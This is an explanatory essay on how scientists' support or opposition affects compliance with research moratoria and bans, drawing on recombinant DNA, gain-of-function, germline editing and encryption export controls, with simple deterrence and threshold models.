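# How Researchers' Support or Opposition Affects Compliance with Research Prohibitions

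## What are research prohibitions, buy-in and compliance?

A research prohibition is any rule or agreement that forbids a line of research, suspends it, or makes it depend on someone's permission. Scientists have occasionally set such limits for themselves, but funders or legislatures have set them more often. Buy-in is the degree to which the researchers under a prohibition accept its aim, its scope and the authority behind it. Compliance means acting within the prohibition, whatever the motive. Either can exist without the other, since a scientist can think a rule foolish and still obey it fully, or sign an open letter supporting it and then break it. Many researchers who accept and obey a rule never help enforce it on others.

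Most of the evidence comes from four cases. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), and they did. Virologists have split over gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties such as easier spread, and over the pauses and funding rules meant to limit it. Scientists and governments broadly agreed that nobody should yet make heritable changes to human embryos, but in 2018 a researcher in China announced the birth of gene-edited babies. In the 1990s American cryptographers openly fought export controls that treated encryption software as a munition.

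The question has now come up about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would prohibit some AI research. It cites the biologists' 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, as evidence that scientists may accept such prohibitions voluntarily.

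### Moratoria, and bans that go by that name

Herzog and Parson (2016) define a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of some specified activity. Their paper, *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, compares twelve moratoria, on matters from whaling to virology. They write that the makers of a moratorium have to settle its scope (which activities stop), its actors (who adopts it and whom it binds) and its termination conditions. A moratorium may end after a fixed period, when some outside event occurs, or when the participants vote to end it.

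A prohibition described as temporary may not be meant to end. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, distinguishes a true pause, pending analysis or some other action, from what he calls "a ban I don't want to call a ban". His model of a true pause is the recombinant DNA moratorium, when scientists stopped while a committee worked out safe practices. His examples of the disguised ban come from American policy on fetal and embryo research. In the mid-1990s Congress wrote its prohibition into the yearly spending bill, so it had to be renewed every year, though its sponsors plainly meant it to be permanent.

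In an earlier episode, federal rules allowed government money for research on in vitro fertilisation only after review by an Ethics Advisory Board. The board lost its budget to another commission in 1980 and closed. Without its review, this research could get no federal money for more than a decade. People called this a de facto moratorium, but Cook-Deegan insists that it was a ban. A fair practical test of whether a prohibition is a moratorium or a ban is whether anybody has the job of meeting the condition for ending it.

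Researchers who support a pause may not support a ban. Cook-Deegan compares the 1970s gene-cloning races to motor racing, where drivers will hold position for a few laps under a caution flag but might not accept a permanent limiter on the engine.

### Whom a prohibition binds, and with what sanction

A voluntary moratorium binds the people who join it. They have no court or budget to back it, and Herzog and Parson note that such a group can often enforce its agreement only through "normative suasion". A researcher who does the suspended work while others refrain risks little more than a bad reputation among colleagues.

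A condition of funding binds whoever takes the money. The current American example is the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, in which the United States Government (2026) withdrew federal support from "dangerous gain-of-function" work. It covers investigators who receive or apply for federal life-science funds, the institutions that receive them and the agencies that award them. An investigator whose project may have entered the prohibited category must halt it and notify the funder within 24 hours. One who fails to recognise and report such work may lose current grants and, for up to five years, eligibility for new ones. Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, and stopping all such research in the United States would take a new statute, according to a footnote in the policy. The recombinant DNA guidelines of the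 National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, are an older rule of this type. They are still in force after nearly fifty years, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August 2026, contains a draft policy on all biohazards that would replace them.

Licences and export controls require anyone who wants to do a listed activity to get permission, whoever is paying. Cook-Deegan writes that under British law a licensing authority oversees embryo research but cannot license genetic changes to germ line cells, the cells that lead to eggs and sperm. Export controls restrict research when sending code or technical data abroad counts as an export. The *Penalties* page of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls on commercial goods and technology, lists up to 20 years in prison and $1 million in fines for each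 criminal violation. As of January 2025, the maximum administrative penalty was $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The bureau can also take away a violator's right to export.

Criminal statutes apply to the widest range of people. Under the Bundestag's *The Embryo Protection Act* (1990), "anyone" who artificially alters the genetic information of a human germ line cell, or attempts to, faces up to five years in prison or a fine. This includes people doing privately funded work. The Act's exceptions include altering a germ cell outside the body if its use for fertilisation has been ruled out. The statute still largely governs the field in Germany, according to *Germline therapy and Embryo Protection Act* from DRZE, the German reference centre for bioethics. Many other countries also have some form of prohibition. *Artificial Intelligence for CRISPR Guide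 RNA Design* (2025) cites a survey of 96 countries, published in 2020, in which about 70 had explicit bans or moratoria on human germline editing.

The harsher forms of prohibition are also harder to correct, so it would be a mistake to rank them by severity alone. Cook-Deegan compares how three countries might have handled a 1995 proposal to spare children a disease of the mitochondria (small structures in the cell with a few genes of their own) by moving the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg. The change would pass to later generations, so most bans on germ line alteration would cover it, although hardly anyone had such a case in mind when writing them. The American review committee had said only that it "will not at present entertain proposals" of this kind, and could reverse that position by announcing the change. The British authority could act only within its statute. In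 Germany the procedure was very likely a crime, and parliament would have had to amend the law to allow it.

Cook-Deegan also thought that scientists would have broken the recombinant DNA guidelines more often if the rules had been less flexible or had been "scientifically suspect". If he is right, a rule that nobody can revise may lose scientists' support when they learn something new.

### Three objects of agreement

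Researchers who dislike a prohibition may be objecting to different things. Charles Thomas of Harvard, who sat on the committee that wrote the recombinant DNA guidelines, objected to their aim and called the dangers "imaginary". Yet when investigators interviewed the people in his laboratory, none of them said he had ever failed to follow the rules.

People who share a policy's aim often disagree about its scope, and many have done so over the 2026 policy. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes scientists who favour tighter regulation but fear that the vague wording will make the rules confusing. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict, as the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*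 (2026). The microbiologists' society ASM also complained that the policy was too broad. In *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, one of the society's officers argued for spending on safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting the research. That is partly an objection to the aim, and objections to aim and scope often occur together. Disputes about scope affect compliance in a way that disputes about aims may not, because people who interpret a rule's scope differently can break the rule while believing they are following it.

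Accepting an authority's right to impose a ban is also different from agreeing with the ban. Many American biomedical researchers thought the federal ban on fetal and IVF research was unwise, but in Cook-Deegan's judgement they complied because they respected Congress's right to set limits, and surely also because they feared what a violation would do to the rest of their work. Herzog and Parson found something close to the reverse among virologists. These researchers paused their work voluntarily, but their statements suggested that they saw unfounded public fear as the main problem and the pause as a way to keep control themselves.

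Researchers' public support for a moratorium is therefore weak evidence that they believe it is needed. They may support it because they think the risk is real. Herzog and Parson point out that researchers may also support a moratorium they consider unnecessary if outsiders are alarmed enough to impose something worse. Either motive can lead to compliance, but the second should fade once the threat of harsher outside restrictions does.

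### Leaders, the bench and the willingness to report

Most of what we know about a profession's opinion comes from its leaders, because they sign the letters and sit on the committees. The committee that proposed the 1974 moratorium was unusually eminent, even for such a group. Its chairman, Paul Berg, won a Nobel Prize six years later, and four other members were past or future laureates. But graduate students and postdoctoral researchers do most of the experiments, and they may see a rule differently or hardly know about it.

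The best-documented breach of the NIH guidelines happened at that level. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoc at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that the NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. He had been in the country for six months, had heard about the approval second-hand by telephone, and apparently did not know that approval and certification were different. Enthusiasm for the guidelines, whether his own or his leaders', would not have prevented that mistake.

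The aftermath is relevant to peer reporting, the disclosure of a suspected violation by a colleague, collaborator or employee. By the beginning of March the laboratory's senior people knew of the problem, and the department's chairman discussed it with the deputy director of NIH. In May the laboratory's directors announced the cloned gene at a press conference without mentioning the breach. The public learned of it on 30 September from a reporter at *Science*. Everyone involved might have sincerely told a pollster that they supported the guidelines. Accepting a rule for oneself means giving up some freedom at the bench, while reporting a colleague can end a job or a friendship, and a survey about the rule alone will not measure this difference. A duty like the 24-hour rule of 2026 does not cover peer reporting, because it requires investigators to report their own work, and it is much harder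 for a postdoc to report the head of the laboratory.

### How to measure compliance

Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, describes compliance as conformity between behaviour and a rule, and distinguishes it from effectiveness, the degree to which the rule brings about a desired change in behaviour. For most of their history, for example, the whaling treaties set catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so compliance looked nearly perfect but meant very little. *How compliance understates effectiveness* makes the same distinction with the Kyoto Protocol. In 2012 one could check whether a state had cut its emissions as required without learning whether the treaty had influenced it. Likewise, researchers who did not want to do an experiment comply with a ban on it. Whether researchers complied with a ban is therefore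 a separate question from whether their buy-in made any difference.

The simplest measure of compliance is the number of known violations. Cook-Deegan reports none during the voluntary phase of the recombinant DNA moratorium and two under the federal guidelines that followed.

Delay is a second measure of compliance. If researchers really stop, the forbidden results should arrive later than they would have, or not at all. Measuring the delay requires estimating when the results would otherwise have arrived, and in a fast-moving field such estimates are little better than guesses.

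Violations and delay should be considered together with displacement, the movement of prohibited work to a country, funder or private setting that the rule does not cover. Cook-Deegan's evidence includes at most one possible violation of the American ban on federal money for IVF research in about two decades, but the research continued in private centres funded by clinical fees and donations. In 1988, Congress's technology analysts concluded that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the field. Moving work abroad does not always avoid a rule, however. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into patients in Israel and Italy in 1980, American rules on human subjects still applied to him because he worked for an American university. He resigned as chair of his department and lost several grants.

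Relabelling, where a researcher describes the work so that it falls outside the rule, is the hardest thing to count. Herzog and Parson report that a few small climate-engineering experiments went ahead through a mixture of private or unrestricted money, regulatory ambiguity and "concealment of intentions". Researchers could also relabel work under the 2026 pathogen policy, because they themselves first declare whether their project falls in a restricted category. A review board may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year, evidently because the drafters saw this problem.

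All these measures share a bias because they capture only what someone outside the laboratory finds out. In *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, a study of one university's attempt to manage laboratory hazards, Huising and Silbey explain that academic laboratories often elude rules because professors have high professional status, outsiders cannot easily follow the work, and what an organisation writes down is only loosely connected to what its members do. Governments can also hide violations. Raustiala adds in a footnote that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its whaling data, so the near-perfect record of compliance with the quotas may have been partly false.

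A count of known violations is therefore a minimum, and comparing two such counts can mislead badly. Suppose researchers in one field break a rule ten times and their colleagues expose half of the breaches, while researchers in a more secretive field break a similar rule forty times and outsiders discover one breach in twenty. The first field will have five known violations and the second will have two. Buy-in could plausibly affect both the number of breaches and the chance that anyone reports them, so a supportive profession might have more known violations than a hostile one even if its members break the rule less often.

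Even after a violation is discovered, investigators may not learn all the facts. NIH and the university both investigated the San Francisco insulin experiment in 1977 and took no further action. Eighteen years later, a federal judge deciding a patent suit over the insulin gene relied on facts that neither investigation had uncovered.

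## How can researchers' support change compliance?

A researcher tempted to break a prohibition has something to gain, perhaps a discovery or a patent, and several things to lose. A simple decision rule sets these against each other. The researcher violates when

benefit > (chance of detection × penalty) + loss of standing + personal reluctance

The product on the right is the standard deterrence calculation used in Gary Becker's 1968 economic theory of crime. Loss of standing is the harm a researcher would suffer if colleagues stopped hiring, inviting or working with him because of a violation. It is an expected loss, since it also depends on whether they find out. Personal reluctance is whatever would hold the researcher back even if nobody could find out.

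Legislators can raise the penalty for a forbidden experiment without scientists' help, but scientists' support affects nearly everything else that deters researchers. Suppose the experiment is worth 10 to a researcher, the penalty is 40 and the chance of detection is 5%. The expected penalty is only 2, so if the researcher and their colleagues are indifferent to the rule, the experiment goes ahead. Now suppose the field supports the prohibition. Colleagues are more willing to report violations, which raises the chance of detection to 15% and the expected penalty to 6. If the expected loss of standing adds 2 and the researcher's own reluctance adds 3, the total is 11 and the researcher refrains. To get the same result in the indifferent field, legislators would have to raise the penalty more than fivefold. These figures are invented, but they show why a weakly enforced rule depends so much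 on researchers' support.

The decision rule does not cover people who break a prohibition by accident, as Axel Ullrich apparently did in San Francisco.

### Restraint when nobody is watching

Self-restraint takes fewer resources than other forms of compliance because nobody has to check it. *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyler, 1990) gives well-known evidence that people obey for reasons other than fear. Interviewers telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984, asked about the police, the courts and the respondents' own obedience to the law, and questioned a random 804 of them again a year later. People who regarded the authorities as legitimate were more likely to comply, and respondents judged legitimacy largely by whether procedures were fair. Having neutral, honest officials who let them state their case mattered more to them than winning.

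Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, describe legitimacy as a felt obligation to obey and trust in the authorities. On this account, a virologist who argued unsuccessfully against a funding rule might still follow it if the agency had given her a fair hearing. It would also explain why the American biomedical researchers in Cook-Deegan's paper obeyed Congress even though they thought it unwise.

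In *Understanding Legal Compliance* (1991), the sociologist V. Lee Hamilton reviewed the book favourably but pointed out that the repeat interviews, the study's great strength, also produced the results most in need of replication. Only 291 people in the second round had had a personal stake in a dealing with the police or courts. She also suspected that the theory might hold only in stable, reasonably prosperous democracies, because fair procedure may not satisfy citizens who are short of food. Similarly, it might not satisfy a scientist whose career a ban would end.

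Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that nobody had plausibly shown that fair treatment by the police makes people more law-abiding. Their later review, *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, covered newer studies and still found no evidence of a causal connection. The correlation is not much in dispute, but it may exist because law-abiding people think better of the police. Tyler replied that experiments in other settings give enough support to act on. If the link isn't causal, a government that consults scientists before restricting them might earn their goodwill without changing what they do.

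For *The Importance of Organizational Justice in Ensuring Research Integrity* (2010), Martinson, Crain and colleagues sent questionnaires in 2006 and 2007 to 5,000 randomly selected faculty in biomedical and social science departments at 50 leading American universities. Respondents who felt unfairly treated at work were more likely to admit misbehaviour and less likely to report exemplary conduct. It is uncertain whether unfair treatment led to the misbehaviour, since people who have misbehaved have a motive to remember being wronged.

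An earlier survey by Brian Martinson, Anderson and Raymond de Vries, published in *Nature* in 2005, is more relevant to rules that scientists do not respect. According to Bioethics Today's *Scientists Behaving Badly*, fewer than 2% of respondents admitted ignoring major aspects of the rules on human subjects, but nearly 8% had circumvented aspects they judged minor. Scientists seem to obey selectively, according to their own opinion of a rule. Opinion probably does not explain the whole gap, because minor requirements come up more often and breaking them has milder consequences.

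In that survey, a third of respondents said they had engaged in at least one of ten serious behaviours within three years. The news site ENN reported a sample of 3,247 scientists and a response rate of roughly 40%, and quoted Mark Frankel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, who warned against applying the results to all scientists. *Scientists Behaving Badly*, a letter in the American microbiologists' society's ASM News, criticized the most common item on the list, which 15.5% admitted. The item combined changing a study's design, methodology or results under pressure from a funder, although changing a design is very different from changing results. Even so, non-compliance with research rules seems common. Agres's *Ain't Misbehavin'?* described a survey of more than 3,000 NIH-funded scientists, half of whom said they had failed to follow grant rules in the previous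 three years.

*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) estimates that about 8% of respondents to a Dutch survey had fabricated or falsified data within the previous three years. The survey collected 6,813 completed questionnaires from academics in all fields. Its two most sensitive questions, on fabrication and falsification, used a randomised response technique, in which chance partly determines each answer, so a "yes" cannot incriminate the respondent.

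Both reluctance and fear of detection seemed to matter. Each standard deviation increase in researchers' support for scientific norms was associated with 21% lower odds of fabrication or falsification, although the confidence interval extended to no effect. Each standard deviation increase in the perceived likelihood that reviewers would detect bad practice was associated with nearly 40% lower odds. Researchers who thought their organisation fair had 9% lower odds of frequently engaging in questionable practices, such as selective citation or poor note-taking, but no clearly lower odds of fabrication or falsification. This supports Martinson's link between unfairness and misbehaviour only for lesser faults. Publication pressure, which is part of the benefit in the decision rule, was associated with 22% higher odds of frequent questionable practices. The response rate was only about 21% at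 the institutions where the team could calculate it.

These surveys are imperfect guides to research prohibitions. Hardly anyone defends fabrication, but a researcher who wants to do forbidden work may sincerely believe it will save lives. Such a researcher could score highly on every scale of scientific norms and still break the prohibition without feeling guilty.

### The chance of being caught

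Criminologists have found that the chance of being caught deters people more than the size of the punishment. A penalty has to be unpleasant, but making an already harsh one harsher seems to add little. In *Deterrence*, Nagin discusses five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who already had two serious convictions with a very long sentence for a third, and it reduced their arrest rate by about 20%. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In two studies of young people reaching the age at which adult courts take over, researchers found no convincing drop in offending, though in one of them the young men did believe they were more likely to be jailed for car theft. But in a randomised trial on unpaid fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a strong incentive to pay.

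Nagin suggests that informal consequences may explain much of this. An arrest can lead to censure by friends and family and loss of social and economic standing, whatever sentence follows, and these may be far worse than the formal penalty. Scientists differ greatly from car thieves, but this part of the argument may apply more strongly to them because their careers depend on what other scientists think.

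Since outsiders can rarely follow laboratory work, detection depends largely on peer reporting. If m people know about a violation and each independently reports it with probability r, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − r)^m. With r at 10%, that chance is 41% if five people know and more than 99% if fifty do. A large project is therefore very hard to keep secret, even in a profession where nine in ten people would say nothing.

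Actual reporting rates may be higher than 10%, at least for ordinary misconduct. In a survey of more than 1,100 researchers at eight European universities, described in the magazine Chemistry World, those in their twenties said they had reported a third of the misconduct they witnessed, and full professors said two-thirds. At those rates, the chance that at least one of two independent witnesses reports would be 56% for researchers in their twenties and 89% for professors. The survey's rates are self-reported, however, and probably too high. Biology faculty in the survey *Perceptions and Predictors of Questionable Research Practices in the Biological Sciences* put the likelihood that they would overlook a collaborator's overbilling at only 15% on average. That is hard to reconcile with the European survey, in which even full professors admitted leaving a third of real cases unreported.

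Colleagues seem to know about far more research misconduct than offenders admit. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* cites meta-analyses in which 2% to 3% of researchers admitted fabrication, falsification or plagiarism within three years, while 14% to 30% had observed it in colleagues. One cannot calculate a reporting rate from these figures, because several witnesses may have seen the same offender and people underreport their own misconduct.

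The formula is most misleading when violators choose who knows. A researcher planning forbidden work will confide in people who seem sympathetic, and their r may be closer to 1% than 10%. With five confidants, the chance of at least one report is 5% if r is 1%, compared with 41% if r is 10%. He Jiankui, who made the gene-edited babies announced in 2018, told several scientists about his plans beforehand, and none of them made the matter public. Witnesses also influence one another. If fifty witnesses all follow the same laboratory head's example, the chance of a report may be hardly higher than with one witness, and each may assume that someone else has already reported the work.

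Broad support for a prohibition makes it much harder for a violator to find fifty sympathisers with the right skills in a field of a thousand, though the violator can still find five. Peer reporting should therefore work best against projects that need large teams or many suppliers, and worst against work that two or three people can do in a spare room. In either case, a report only helps if the recipient acts on it. Senior people in San Francisco knew about the insulin experiment for months before the public did.

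Respondents in the Dutch survey thought reviewers were more likely than collaborators to detect questionable practices. Gopalakrishna and colleagues found no clear association between fear of detection by collaborators and either fabrication or falsification. The estimate is imprecise, but it does not support the assumption that researchers behave well because a collaborator might report them.

### Money, journals and a usable boundary

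Supporters of a prohibition can also make violations less rewarding. Programme officers can refuse a grant, editors can reject a paper, and potential collaborators can decline to share samples or skills. In the early 2000s, after two publications that some people thought would help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals made a legally non-binding agreement to screen papers for material that could be misused. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give this as an example of an informal convention that may still have restrained people.

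How well this route works depends on how many gatekeepers must approve a project. If a project needs approval from five separate bodies, and each refuses with probability 20%, the chance that at least one blocks it is 67%. If it needs money from only one of five possible funders, and each refuses with probability 80%, the chance that at least one pays is also 67%. So a project may go ahead even if most funders disapprove, while one conscientious ethics committee can stop it if nobody can bypass the committee. Refusing publication removes some of the reward, but it comes after the experiment and so does not reduce the danger of a laboratory accident.

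Researchers who support a prohibition can help define what it covers, since they usually know better than anyone which experiments are dangerous and which only look dangerous. An overbroad rule makes potential violators of people whose projects are valuable and harmless. A vague rule gives violators a plausible excuse, which lowers the expected penalty, and leaves colleagues unsure whether they have seen a violation. In the European survey, researchers were more likely to report clear-cut offences, such as plagiarism and data falsification, so a clear rule probably improves peer reporting as well as self-restraint.

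The researchers who know a field best can help regulators write a prohibition, but they often have projects of their own near the line between permitted and prohibited work, and they may draw that line so that their projects are permitted. A regulator cannot easily distinguish this from good technical advice, because both come from the same people and use the same vocabulary.

### What opponents can do

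The decision rule helps to show how opponents' options for avoiding a prohibition differ. Someone who evades it in secret relies on a low chance of detection. Relabelling an experiment as something else lowers that chance further. It also lowers the researcher's reluctance to break the rule, since they may come to believe the new description. A researcher who moves to a country without the rule may escape the penalty, and loses little standing if colleagues there approve of the work.

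Researchers who oppose a prohibition can sue or lobby for its repeal openly and lawfully while still obeying it. If they succeed, the prohibition ends for everybody, so a few determined litigants may do more to end a restriction than many quiet violators. Open opposition can also improve a rule when a court or legislature forces its makers to justify its scope. Surveys on fairness suggest that a regulator who treats all critics as likely violators may well lead them to break the rule.

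Opponents can weaken a prohibition without doing any of this. If they don't report violators and keep reviewing, hiring and citing them as before, two terms in the decision rule shrink for everyone else.

### When one defector is enough

Some prohibitions fail if even one researcher defects. Once someone has published the recipe for a dangerous virus, other virologists' restraint achieves little. If n researchers could do the work and each defects with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one defection is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, this is about 10% for ten researchers and 63% for a hundred.

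Greater support for a prohibition lowers each researcher's chance of defecting (p), while growth in the field raises the number of researchers (n). If support cuts p from 1% to 0.1%, the risk of at least one defection among a hundred researchers falls from 63% to about 10%. If the field then grows to a thousand researchers, the risk returns to 63%, which is a concern in a crowded, fast-growing field such as AI. The risk also accumulates over time. If ten researchers each have a 1% chance of defecting in any given year, the chance of at least one defection over ten years is about 63%, assuming that both researchers and years are independent.

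Bostrom and colleagues analyse a version of this problem in which nobody is selfish. Each agent wants to act only if the action would serve the common good, but can only estimate its value with some random error. When the true value is negative, most agents will see that it is, but the more agents there are, the more likely it is that at least one will overestimate the value enough to go ahead. The agent with the most optimistic estimate therefore decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

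In one of the paper's examples, the true value of an action is −1, and the errors in agents' estimates of it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then misjudges the action as beneficial about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, even though none of them is biased and the average of their estimates would usually be right.

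An opinion poll may therefore be a poor guide to the risk of defection. The formula uses the same p for everyone, but researchers differ. If ninety-nine of a hundred researchers would never defect and one would do so with probability 50%, the average p is 0.5%. The formula then gives a 39% chance of at least one defection, but the true chance is 50%. For a given average, this kind of variation always raises the chance that someone defects. Errors that researchers share lower it, because people who make the same mistakes tend to act together or not at all.

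A defector also doesn't have to be a habitual rule-breaker. In *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries and found that questionable practices were widespread but not systematic. Occasional lapses by many people may be tolerable in ordinary research, where others can correct the results, but not under a prohibition that fails at the first breach.

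Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies for the unilateralist's curse. Researchers can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. They can also ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour, and require a higher estimated value before going ahead. Or they can defer to a group decision that they privately think is mistaken, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They cite the 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium as a case in which researchers held back until they could decide jointly. Deferring to the group requires researchers to accept the authority behind a prohibition but not its aim, so it could work even in a divided field.

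Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own advice, which is that mavericks who ignored their contemporaries brought about much of what people now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, when most people with the same access presumably thought it wrong to do so. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than harmful ones, and that scientists today need less encouragement to act alone because they win prizes for originality. This reply is reasonable, but it can't settle any particular case, since a lone defector does good if the prohibition is a mistake. The formula gives the chance that someone will break a prohibition but doesn't show whether the prohibition deserves obedience.

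### How one defection leads to others

Researchers also watch one another, which the analysis so far has left out. A scientist who would never be the first to break a moratorium may break it once three rivals have. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains this kind of behavior with thresholds. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Under the decision rule, each visible defection reduces the standing that the next defector would lose. It may also increase the benefit of defecting, because researchers do not want to lose a race by obeying.

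Suppose ten laboratories are under a voluntary moratorium, and each has a threshold, which is the number of other laboratories it must see defect before it defects too. Laboratory A's threshold is 0, so it will defect whatever the others do. B's is 1, C's is 2, and so on up to J, whose threshold is 9. A defects, which leads B to defect, then C, until all ten have resumed the work. If B's director supported the moratorium a little more strongly, so that B's threshold was 2 instead of 1, the average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but A would be the only laboratory to defect, because none of the others would defect after seeing just one defection.

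In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. All 100 people end up rioting, but if someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only one person riots. In general, the proportion who have joined at the next step equals the proportion whose thresholds are at or below the proportion who have joined so far. The process ends when the proportion who have joined no longer changes.

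Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A moratorium that collapses may have had almost as much support as one that holds. The model also suggests that extra support matters most among the laboratories likely to defect second or third, which are probably close competitors of the first. Persuading laboratory J, which would not have defected early anyway, achieves nothing if B is ready to follow A.

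Whether researchers reach their thresholds depends on what they believe others are doing, and they can be wrong. Secrecy may protect compliance for a while by hiding the first defection, but suspicion can undermine it. Anderson and her colleagues asked early- and mid-career scientists whether they agreed with the traditional norms of science, whether they followed them and whether others did. *How closely do we conform to Merton's norms?*, by the transparency group BITSS, describes the answers as a striking dissonance. The Dutch researchers showed a similar gap. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their own subscription to scientific norms at 6.1 on average and their colleagues' adherence at 4.2. If scientists under a moratorium think as poorly of one another, some may wrongly conclude that their rivals have already defected, and defect too.

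## Why did biologists keep to the recombinant DNA moratorium?

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry, and joins it to a piece of DNA from another organism. A bacterium that takes up the altered plasmid copies it at every division, so a gene from a frog or a human can soon be in vast numbers of cells.

Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford gave up one such experiment well before anyone proposed a moratorium. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student there, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. An instructor, Robert Pollack, feared the experiment might cause cancer in people and urged Berg to stop. He and a colleague also drafted a warning to *Science* and *Nature*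 but never sent it, according to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022). Berg saw no real danger at first but agreed to stop that winter. Mertz later made the hybrid DNA in a test tube and then sterilised it, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025).

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of UCSF told the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and grown the result in *E. coli*. Graduate students at the meeting asked for a response. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences to ask for a committee to study the hazards, and *Science* published their letter that September. The Academy chose Berg to lead the committee. By then other scientists were asking for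 plasmids to do the tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up, and he recalled in Time's *Doomsday* that he "was really shocked".

The committee's letter appeared in July 1974. In it Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- Type 1 was the construction of new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. It included new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with that combination already existed in nature.
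- Type 2 was the joining of DNA from any animal virus, cancer-causing or not, to a plasmid or other DNA that replicates by itself.

The committee asked colleagues only to weigh carefully any plans to join ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. It also asked the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risks.

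About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards matched to the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as hoods and air locks, and biological ones, chiefly bacteria unable to survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed to keep deferring a few experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and cloning toxin genes.

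NIH's new advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules and then spent more than a year turning it into guidelines, which NIH released on 23 June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists work through glove ports in airtight cabinets. They bound institutions that took NIH money for this research, but American companies using their own money could legally ignore them. Other federal agencies soon adopted the guidelines for their own grants, and Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow them, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

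### Was the moratorium "universally observed"?

That phrase comes from the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which offers no evidence for the claim. Cook-Deegan writes more carefully that nobody knows of a violation in the voluntary phase.

No academic biologist is known to have broken the moratorium, and it is hard to see how anyone could know more than that. The moratorium was voluntary and had no inspectors. Someone who did a deferred experiment would have had to publish it to get any credit, and colleagues would surely have noticed a paper about tumour-virus DNA in *E. coli* in the autumn of 1974. They would have been much less likely to notice someone who started early and published after Asilomar. "Universally" would also have to cover secret military laboratories, including those in which the Soviet Union was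 working on biological weapons in the same years.

The library's account also describes a moratorium on recombinant DNA research in general, which overstates how much biologists held back. The Berg letter covered two types of experiment, and biologists could still do many others lawfully and honourably.

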